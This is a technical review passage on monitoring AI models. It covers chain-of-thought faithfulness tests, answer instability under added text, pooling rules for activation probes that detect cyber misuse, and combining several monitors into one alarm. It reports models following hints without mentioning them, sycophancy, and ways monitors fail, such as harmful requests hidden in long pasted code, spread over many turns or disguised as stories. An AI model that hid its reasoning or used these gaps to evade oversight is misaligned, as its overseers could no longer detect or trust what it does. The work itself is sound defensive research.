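A monitor that sees only the final answer has much less information. A keyword search of Young's data found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

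How often a model follows hints is separate from how often it fails to mention the hints it followed. A model that follows 40% of hints and leaves a quarter of those unmentioned has a hidden-following rate of 10%. So does a model that follows 12.5% and leaves four fifths of those unmentioned, but its reasoning is much less useful to a monitor. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot and Hao measured both rates in 11 models. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked near the middle for leaving them unmentioned. GPT-5.5 left them unmentioned most often but was only moderately likely to follow them.

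They also compared hints that state the answer with hints that require a calculation. One of the harder hints gives the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. With X = 23 and D = 3, the remainder is 2, so the answer is C. With simple hints, the rate of hidden following was 3 to 38 percentage points above the rate at which models chose the same option without a hint. With the harder hints, the difference was at most 5 points. When models did follow a harder hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

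This is encouraging if dangerous tasks also require written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) similarly argues that most safety analyses may not need reasoning that is faithful in every situation. But Dhoot and Hao note that models may have followed fewer of the harder hints because they couldn't work them out, or because they were less inclined to follow a hint covertly once they had to reason about it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

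### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Reasoning can omit a hint and still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took reasoning written in response to a hinted prompt and moved it to the same prompt without the hint. They then measured

indirect effect = E[p(plain prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(plain prompt, plain reasoning)],

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. They used only reasoning that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was also significant in some tests of larger models, including Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence, as in the hint experiment from *Thought Branches*.

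Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair criticism of using the hint test to measure whether reasoning matters. It is less reassuring for a monitor, who would read an argument for the wrong answer without learning why the model came to favour it.

They also measured the probability that at least one of k sampled chains mentions the hint. For gemma-3-4b-it with the professor hint, this probability was close to 0.9 at k = 16. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the result would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A high score is therefore possible even when 87% of chains omit the hint. The judge used to detect mentions was also weak, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct according to the researchers' own labels.

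*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates several properties that a single faithfulness rate can mix together. Reasoning is complete if it captures all the information in the prompt that matters to the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. The hint test checks for one kind of incompleteness, while truncating or corrupting the reasoning tests necessity.

### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

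Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the standard tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there.

The score for each test is the share of answers that changed, averaged over the intervention points. For truncation, it was 0.44 on algebra problems but only 0.02 on easy science questions. The mean over all eight tasks was 0.15, which doesn't represent either task. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the full-size model's answer less often than it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without writing anything.

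Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a version of the corruption test on three newer models, one of them trained to reason at length. They took a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The table shows the share of continuations that they classed as following the error to a wrong answer.

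| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's pooled rate was 27.8%, but its rate on individual MMLU subjects ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%. In general, Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. Human annotators disagreed with some of the BIG-Bench Hard labels. On a random sample, they put Gemma's rate at 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the gap between benchmarks is smaller than in the table but in the same direction.

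Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to task difficulty, and only 0.8% to whether the edit changed a number or some text. The second figure is low partly because the type of edit has opposite effects on different tasks, which cancel out. In multistep arithmetic, 64.5% of Gemma's continuations went wrong after a number was changed, compared with 18.6% after a change to the text. On logic expressions and counting problems, changing a number caused fewer errors than changing the text, by 4 and 8 percentage points respectively.

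The reasoning model followed fewer errors, but this doesn't show whether it ignored the corrupted step or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to distinguish the two by using a language model as a judge. Among the Gemma continuations that did not follow the error, the judge classed between 4% and 89% as silently ignoring it, depending on how its instructions were worded.

Different edits can also give different impressions of the same model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that removing the last part of the reasoning disturbed answers less than inserting a wrong value there, especially in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models often copied the wrong value. The end of the reasoning would therefore seem to matter a lot in a corruption test but hardly at all in a truncation test.

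Many of these tests, including Jia and Mu's, use only questions that the model initially answered correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Restricting the questions this way keeps mistakes in the original answer from confusing the result, but it also excludes the reasoning behind the model's errors, as some of the circuit studies did.

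### The same accuracy from different answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, then answers them again with irrelevant text added to the prompt. If 40 answers change from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, the model gets only 2 fewer right, and accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. But 78 answers (7.8%) have switched between right and wrong. The cancellation ratio from the first section is 1 − 2/78, or about 0.97.

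Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for this pattern in eight models. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, filtered out common English words, and joined the rest into ten passages of 10,000 tokens. They put these passages before a total of 1,690 questions from four datasets: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

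Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of the ten passages. The researchers turned extended reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level where they couldn't turn it off. For each question i, they calculated

Δᵢ = accuracy with added text − accuracy without it.

The mean of Δᵢ is the change in overall accuracy. Gains and losses can cancel in that mean, but not in the mean of |Δᵢ|, which the researchers call instability. They also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, with an estimate of sampling noise subtracted from the last two columns.

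| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Loss on worst tenth (points) |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
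| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Across all four datasets, overall accuracy changed by at most 1 point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. The Gemini result also had the highest instability in the study, 13.6 points, but much of that was net improvement rather than gains and losses that cancelled out.

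Instability is the average absolute change in accuracy per question, so it doesn't show what share of answers flipped. A value of 5 points could mean that 5% of the questions went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, or that 10% of the questions each changed by 50 points. In practice, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change.

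The measure also hides some of the variation, because the researchers averaged over the ten passages before taking the absolute value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time when no text is added, every time after five of the passages, and never after the other five. Its average accuracy with the passages is also one half, so Δᵢ is 0 and the question counts as perfectly stable.

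### Separating real changes from chance

Some answers would change between runs even without the added text. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two runs give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose that 156 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example have p = 0.5 and the model's results on the rest never vary. Running the same prompts twice would then change 78 outcomes on average, 39 in each direction. A split of 40 and 38 is close to the split we would expect if the added text had no effect.

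The necessary control is to run the unchanged prompt many times. Zhang and colleagues randomly resampled the 20 answers each model gave without added text. They treated some resamples as the baseline and others as if they came from prompts with added text, then calculated instability as usual. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate how much instability would appear by chance. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting the chance level of 2.2 points from the measured 4.6 gives the 2.4 points in the table. The researchers describe this subtraction as a correction for noise rather than an unbiased estimate of the effect.

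The loss on the worst tenth of questions could be overstated, because choosing the questions with the largest measured losses favors those whose losses were large by chance. As a second check, the researchers chose the questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on the other half. The losses were 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral Large 3, slightly more than the figures in the table, so chance doesn't explain the large losses.

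Hint tests need a similar control. Adding any text can change an answer, so some switches to the hinted option may not be caused by what the hint says. In those cases, the reasoning has no influence to acknowledge. Young ran each question only once without a hint. Dhoot and Hao's comparison with the no-hint rate is better, but it still doesn't account for the effect of adding text.

### Which questions changed

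The affected questions differed almost completely between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' values of Δᵢ was 0.00. Sampling noise can't explain this, because each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its runs. A developer therefore can't find one model's vulnerable questions by testing a different model.

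Ambiguous wording didn't predict which questions the added text would affect. A model's uncertainty without that text modestly predicted the size of the effect (rank correlation 0.21), but not its direction. For GPT-5.4, most of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while nearly all of those on SimpleQA were factual errors.

Random tokens, web pages and earlier questions with their answers made GPT-5.4 unstable, as meaningless strings did. The affected questions partly overlapped across these types of text, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Even ten tokens of random strings had some effect. Longer passages generally had more, although for GPT-5.5 the loss on the worst tenth stopped growing after 100 tokens. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100, but at only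 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but going from medium to high did not reduce its worst losses further. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for models that reason at length, though some questions were still badly affected.

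### Interpreting stable and changed answers

A stable answer doesn't prove that the model used its written reasoning. Gemma still reached the right answer in about 96% of the corrupted GSM8K chains, as we would expect if it could solve most of the problems without the written steps. A model that answered entirely from memory and wrote irrelevant reasoning would look perfectly consistent.

A stable answer does not prove that the written reasoning was inaccurate. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 internally by combining the tens and the units, and writes down those same steps. If a researcher corrupts one of the written steps and the model still answers 42, the original text was unnecessary but described the calculation correctly. Jia and Mu make the same distinction and claim only to measure how far the text constrains the answer.

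A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was false either. If irrelevant text causes an arithmetic slip in a model's written working, and the wrong answer follows from that slip, the working accurately records how the model went wrong. In a corruption test, a changed answer is evidence that the model relied on the written working, but weaker evidence that it relied on each step, since it may only have copied the last value.

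Different behaviours can produce the same consistency score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine particular questions and test individual reasoning steps, preferably by resampling the steps rather than editing them by hand.

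## Probes that combine scores across tokens

The tests in the previous section average over many questions, but averaging can also hide a problem within a single text. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Developers use probes to watch for misuse because they take little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. But a probe scores each token separately, so the developer has to combine thousands of token scores, sometimes a million, into one score for the whole text, a step called pooling.

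Pooling involves no perturbation. The scores differ because they come from different positions in the text.

### Rules for pooling

The simplest probe gives token j the score

sⱼ = w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the token's activation at one layer and w is a vector of weights learned from labelled examples. The table shows the main ways to pool the scores of n tokens.

| Pooling rule | Score for the text |
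|--|--|
| Mean | (1/n) × Σⱼ sⱼ |
| Maximum | maxⱼ sⱼ |
| Softmax-weighted | Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) |
| Attention | Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ) (v · xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | maxₜ (1/r) × (sₜ₋ᵣ₊₁ + … + sₜ) |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ) |

Softmax weighting averages the token scores, giving more weight to higher ones. The result is close to the mean when the temperature φ is large and approaches the maximum as φ nears zero. An attention probe learns a vector q that sets each token's weight and a vector v that sets its score, so a token can get a lot of weight without scoring high. The rolling rule averages every run of r consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

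MultiMax, which *Speculative Probing* (2026) writes in the form above, uses several learned directions vₕ, called heads. It takes the highest token score for each head and adds these scores together. Here yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network transforms it.

The developer flags a text if its score exceeds a threshold. The same threshold usually has to work for short and long texts.

### Ten tokens among 10,000

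Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token text each score 5, and the other scores are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These tokens add 50 to the total, which raises the mean by only 0.005. By the square-root rule, noise typically moves the mean by 0.01, so the mean is almost useless for detecting them.

The maximum detects the signal, but the highest of 10,000 noise scores averages about 3.9. A 10-token rolling mean does better because it keeps the signal at 5 when the window lines up with it, and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The highest window in a harmless text then averages about 1.2.

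The table adds a text of a million tokens containing the same ten-token signal.

| Pooling rule | 10,000 tokens, harmless | 10,000 tokens, with signal | 1,000,000 tokens, harmless | 1,000,000 tokens, with signal |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Mean | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Softmax-weighted (φ = 1) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.004 |
| Maximum | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 1.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

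Softmax weighting works at 10,000 tokens, where the ten signal tokens get about 8% of the total weight. At a million tokens they get 0.09%, and the signal almost disappears. Using the maximum score instead produces more false positives as texts get longer. A threshold just below 5 would flag about 0.3% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens, but about 25% of those with a million.

A rolling window can also be too wide. With r = 1,000, the signal adds only 0.05 to the window's average and no longer stands out from the noise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that smoothing over about 16 tokens worked best in real classifiers and that too much smoothing hurt performance.

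In real scores, neighbouring tokens share context, so their errors are correlated and a rolling mean removes less of the error than it does with this noise. A harmless text about computer security may also score slightly high throughout, and averaging over a longer text on the same subject would not remove that error.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They wanted to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training probes on prompts that long takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts.

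The long test prompts combined short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, and used the same data to set the threshold. The table gives error rates on the test data. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, including some not shown.

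| Design | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
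| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The mean probe caught most of the short attacks but missed nearly all of the long ones. The attention probe also missed most of the long attacks, as the softmax row in the worked example suggests. The paper introduces MultiMax to fix attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long text, but in these results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts.

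MultiMax caught almost every long attack but flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1%. Each extra token or head gives a harmless prompt another chance to get a high score. An attention probe switched to MultiMax pooling only after training flagged 44.0% of harmless long prompts.

The design they selected for further experiments combines attention with a rolling window. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest:

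score = maxₜ [ Σ αⱼ vⱼ / Σ αⱼ ], summing over the 10 tokens ending at t,

where αⱼ is a token's attention weight and vⱼ is its score. Irrelevant text outside the window can't dilute the average, and a single noisy token has less influence than under MultiMax. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, without doing worse than ordinary attention on short attacks.

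The weighted error is also an average that can mislead. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic at least ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare among real prompts. As a result, the attention probe has a lower weighted error than MultiMax despite missing 87.9% of long attacks. A developer who looked only at the last column could deploy a probe that attackers can evade by pasting in a lot of code.

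AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, reached a similar solution. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs, and the best one takes both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature across the tokens. The probes were trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to compare designs, so the result is weaker evidence that short prompts are enough. AlphaEvolve's final design and the selected probe were statistically indistinguishable.

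An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues also compared the designs on public classification datasets where the training and test texts were similar. Attention probes did slightly better there, so the advantage of rolling windows seems to depend on the shift from short training texts to long test texts.

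### Attacks that still got through

The selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation gradually becomes harmful. Its training data included only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed fewer of both kinds.

Changing the pooling rule does little for these attacks if no part of the text scores high. The linear probe with a moving average caught most of them, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Better token scores or sending uncertain cases to a second monitor, which the next section covers, would probably help more.

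The long attacks also favoured rules based on a maximum, because each attack contained a short harmful request surrounded by unrelated code. An attacker could instead spread a harmful project over many steps that look harmless individually. The multi-turn results, which are the closest test of this, were much worse.

Even so, the findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

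### Evidence spread across a conversation

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), an earlier study, favoured averages. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues used probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets.

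Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The maximum, a 40-token rolling mean and the last token's score did worse. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. For example, the word "dose" means something different in a question about a child's medicine than in a joke about coffee. The maximum came close to the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify the stakes.

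The texts were also much shorter than Gemini's long prompts, at no more than about 4,000 tokens, so they contained less irrelevant text to dilute the evidence. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

Some hand-written prompts showed that averaging can hide high-stakes text. In one, the probe's score fell when a request for help harassing people came after a request for a holiday itinerary. In another, the word "jammer" scored high, but the attention probe gave more weight to the harmless words "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. Learned weights can therefore hide a local signal even in a short prompt.

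*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared pooling rules on several behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). On high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, the best mean-pooled probe scored 0.774, compared with 0.755 for attention pooling and about 0.69 for the last token. These results agree with the earlier study.

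On sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, the order reversed. Last-token pooling was best, at 0.879 on a new set of arithmetic questions, and the mean was worst. In the training data, a sycophantic reply might say that Bishkek is in Germany and an honest one that it is in Kyrgyzstan, with the rest of the reply the same.

Averaging can dilute a signal even in short texts like these replies, which are only about a dozen tokens long. If one token out of 12 carries a difference of 5, the mean differs by 0.42 and has typical noise of 0.29, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 5 to about 1.4. The attention probe did nearly as well as last-token pooling because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim.

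This result reflects the dataset as much as it does sycophancy. In ordinary conversation, a flattering reply may differ from an honest one in places other than the end. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether the probes could tell sycophancy from correct agreement, which also repeats the user's claim.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of tokens were formatting markers identical in every example. The researchers excluded them because they diluted the pooled signal.

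### Learning features before taking the maximum

The maximum can also fail because of what it is applied to. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements in a model's answers. They tested three models on four sets of questions, giving 12 settings.

The probe takes the highest value of each feature across the tokens and combines these values into one score, instead of taking the highest token score. When the features were raw activation values, using the maximum did worse than using the mean in 9 of the 12 settings. When the probe first computed 256 learned features for each token, the maximum did better than the mean in all 12.

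Taking the maximum across tokens before computing features can discard information the probe needs. Suppose a false answer has a token with activation (1, 1), while a true answer has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens gives (1, 1) for both answers, so no later step can tell them apart. If the probe first computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) for each token, the maximum across tokens is 1 for the false answer and 0 for the true one.

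On one set of trivia questions with Llama-3.3-70B, learning features before pooling raised the AUROC of maximum pooling from 0.880 to 0.937. The AUROC of mean pooling hardly changed, from 0.913 to 0.911. This makes sense because averaging activations and then applying a linear function gives the same result as applying the function and then averaging, so only the non-linear part of the feature step can make a difference for mean pooling.

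The answers in those tests averaged only 6 to 35 tokens. On longer answers, with a median of about 740 tokens, the maximum scored 0.783 and the mean 0.759 for one model, while both scored 0.739 for the other. Fujikawa and Sato counted a long answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of the checked names and other entities lacked support. Labelling answers by proportion may favour the mean more than labelling them by a single error would.

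### False alarms from isolated words

A harmless question from a chemist can contain the same technical terms as a request for help with a chemical weapon. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that rules based on a maximum or a softmax rely too much on a few such terms. They average the scores in 16-token windows, then take the mean of the eight highest window averages. During training, they also penalize uneven scores among the suspicious parts of harmless conversations.

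The chemistry tests with Llama-3.1-8B used a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. The rolling attention design from the Gemini study scored 70.1%, a softmax-weighted method 78.9% and the eight-window mean 81.0%. Adding the training penalty raised the eight-window score to 81.7%. The gain from eight windows was between 1 and 2 points in all three models tested, and repeated training runs sometimes varied by more than that.

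Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight windows are not independent evidence, and one token with a very high score can raise all eight. Windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test of whether the evidence comes from several places. He and colleagues also report that false alarms remain a problem in long expert conversations, where technical terms appear throughout.

### Monitoring during long sessions

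A probe that runs while a model is working has to score the text before it is complete. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that updates a small memory after each token, so each token's score can depend on earlier tokens without being an average over the whole session. The system raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold.

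They divided sessions into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. On a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some with about a million tokens, it flagged 0.56%, compared with 1.62% for an attention probe.

The attention probe did slightly better than the probe with memory on isolated requests. It caught 81.1% of harmful ones, compared with 78.7%, and had a similar false-alarm rate. This fits the other evidence that attention works well on short texts.

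When Alfano and colleagues trained probes with one label per session, the probes became better at identifying harmful sessions but worse at finding the harmful part. Every method they tested detected harm less accurately as the amount of earlier text grew. However, that comparison included only 29 sessions with at least 128,000 tokens of earlier text, and differences in content could explain part of the decline.

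### When to use a mean

Suppose a signal raises the scores of k tokens by an amount a, in a text of n tokens with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The mean rises by ak/n and has a typical error of 1/√n, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

(ak/n) / (1/√n) = ak/√n.

In the first worked example, the ratio is 5 × 10/100 = 0.5. To reach a ratio of 5 with tokens that score 5, the signal has to cover √n of the text's n tokens. That is 100 tokens in a text of 10,000, or 1,000 in a text of a million.

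If every token in the 10,000-token text scores 0.05 higher than usual, the ratio is 0.05 × 10,000/100 = 5, so the signal is easy to detect from the mean. The highest score also rises by 0.05, but it normally varies by about 0.3 from one text to another, so the signal would be too small to detect from the maximum.

A mean therefore suits weak evidence spread over most of a text, such as the tone or stakes of a conversation. A rolling window of roughly the request's length is much better for detecting a short harmful request in a long document. A developer who doesn't know which kind of signal to expect has reason not to rely on the mean alone, because attackers are likely to add irrelevant text to a prompt, which takes almost no effort.

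## Combining several monitors into one alarm

A developer can run several monitors on the same text, such as a probe, a keyword filter and a language model that reads the conversation. Each gives a score for how likely the text is to be harmful, and the developer has to turn the scores into one decision. This resembles pooling token scores within one probe, except that the scores come from different monitors. Combining them helps most if the monitors make different mistakes.

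### Four rules and their false alarms

Suppose five monitors, each trained on a different kind of harm, read a request for help making a toxin. The chemistry monitor scores it 0.9 and the other four each score it 0.05. The alarm threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Result | Alarm? |
|--|--|--|
| Average of the scores | 0.22 | No |
| Majority vote | 1 vote out of 5 | No |
| Any one monitor (the maximum) | 0.9 | Yes |
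| Learned weights, with share w on the chemistry monitor | 0.05 + 0.85w | Only if w is at least 0.53 |

Learned weights, which the developer fits to labelled examples, would catch this request if the chemistry monitor had more than half of the total weight. But two specialists can't both have more than half, so no fixed set of weights works for every kind of harm at this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the request, but would also flag any text that all five monitors score as very slightly suspicious.

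Letting any one monitor raise the alarm can produce more false alarms than requiring a majority vote. If five monitors each flag 1% of harmless texts, independently of one another, the first rule flags about 4.9% of harmless texts (1 − 0.99⁵) and a majority vote flags only about 0.001%. If the monitors all wrongly flag the same texts, the rate is 1% under either rule.

To compare the rules fairly, the developer has to give each one the same overall false-alarm rate. Holding the any-monitor rule to 1% requires reducing each of the five monitors' rates to about 0.2%, which makes each monitor miss more harmful text. Suppose the scores on harmless text are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a harmful text raises one monitor's score by 4, the any-monitor rule catches it 87% of the time, while averaging catches it only 30% of the time. If it raises all five scores by 1.5, the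 any-monitor rule catches it 36% of the time and averaging catches it 85% of the time.

A developer can also raise an alarm only when two monitors both flag a text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends this when the monitors raise false alarms on different texts, and recommends raising an alarm when any monitor flags a text if they miss different ones. In its test on name-prediction prompts, requiring agreement between a monitor that reads internal features and a hand-written rule removed all the false alarms without losing any detections. But the researchers had tuned the rule to the sentence patterns used in the test, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones.

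### The floor set by shared errors

The square-root rule for averages assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that each of k monitors has an error with variance s², and that any two monitors' errors have correlation r. The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k²:

[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

As k grows, the second term shrinks to zero but the first stays at r s². With s = 1 and r = 0.4, the variance is 1 for one monitor, 0.52 for five and 0.43 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.4 however many monitors the developer adds.

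Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of independent monitors, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). This number can't exceed 1/r, so when the correlation r is 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent monitors.

### How alike language models' errors are

Most of the evidence on correlated errors comes from models that answer questions or judge text, rather than from monitors that look for harm. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But when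 both models were wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score on the first dataset by only 0.2 points, and having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

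The figure of 2.2 is partly due to ambiguous questions, on which any judge is likely to disagree with the majority label. When Kohli drew ten labels per question at random from the human answers, they were worth only 5.8 votes on the same measure. It is therefore fairer to compare the models with about six votes than with nine.

Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges still supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Choosing judges that complement each other helped more than adding judges. Replacing at most two members of a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed judges were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

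A vote can also discard a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. This resembles the toxin example, where one monitor was right but was outvoted. An alarm can avoid this by going off whenever any one monitor flags a problem, if the developer can tolerate the false alarms. The same rule wouldn't work for a quiz, because the models give conflicting answers.

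### When every monitor misses

The any-monitor rule misses a harmful text only when every monitor misses it. The correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine how often that happens. Suppose three monitors each miss half of the harmful texts, and every pair has a correlation of zero. If the three are fully independent, they all miss 12.5% of these texts. But if the number of monitors that miss is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally likely, they all miss 25%. If the number is always even, they never all miss the same text.

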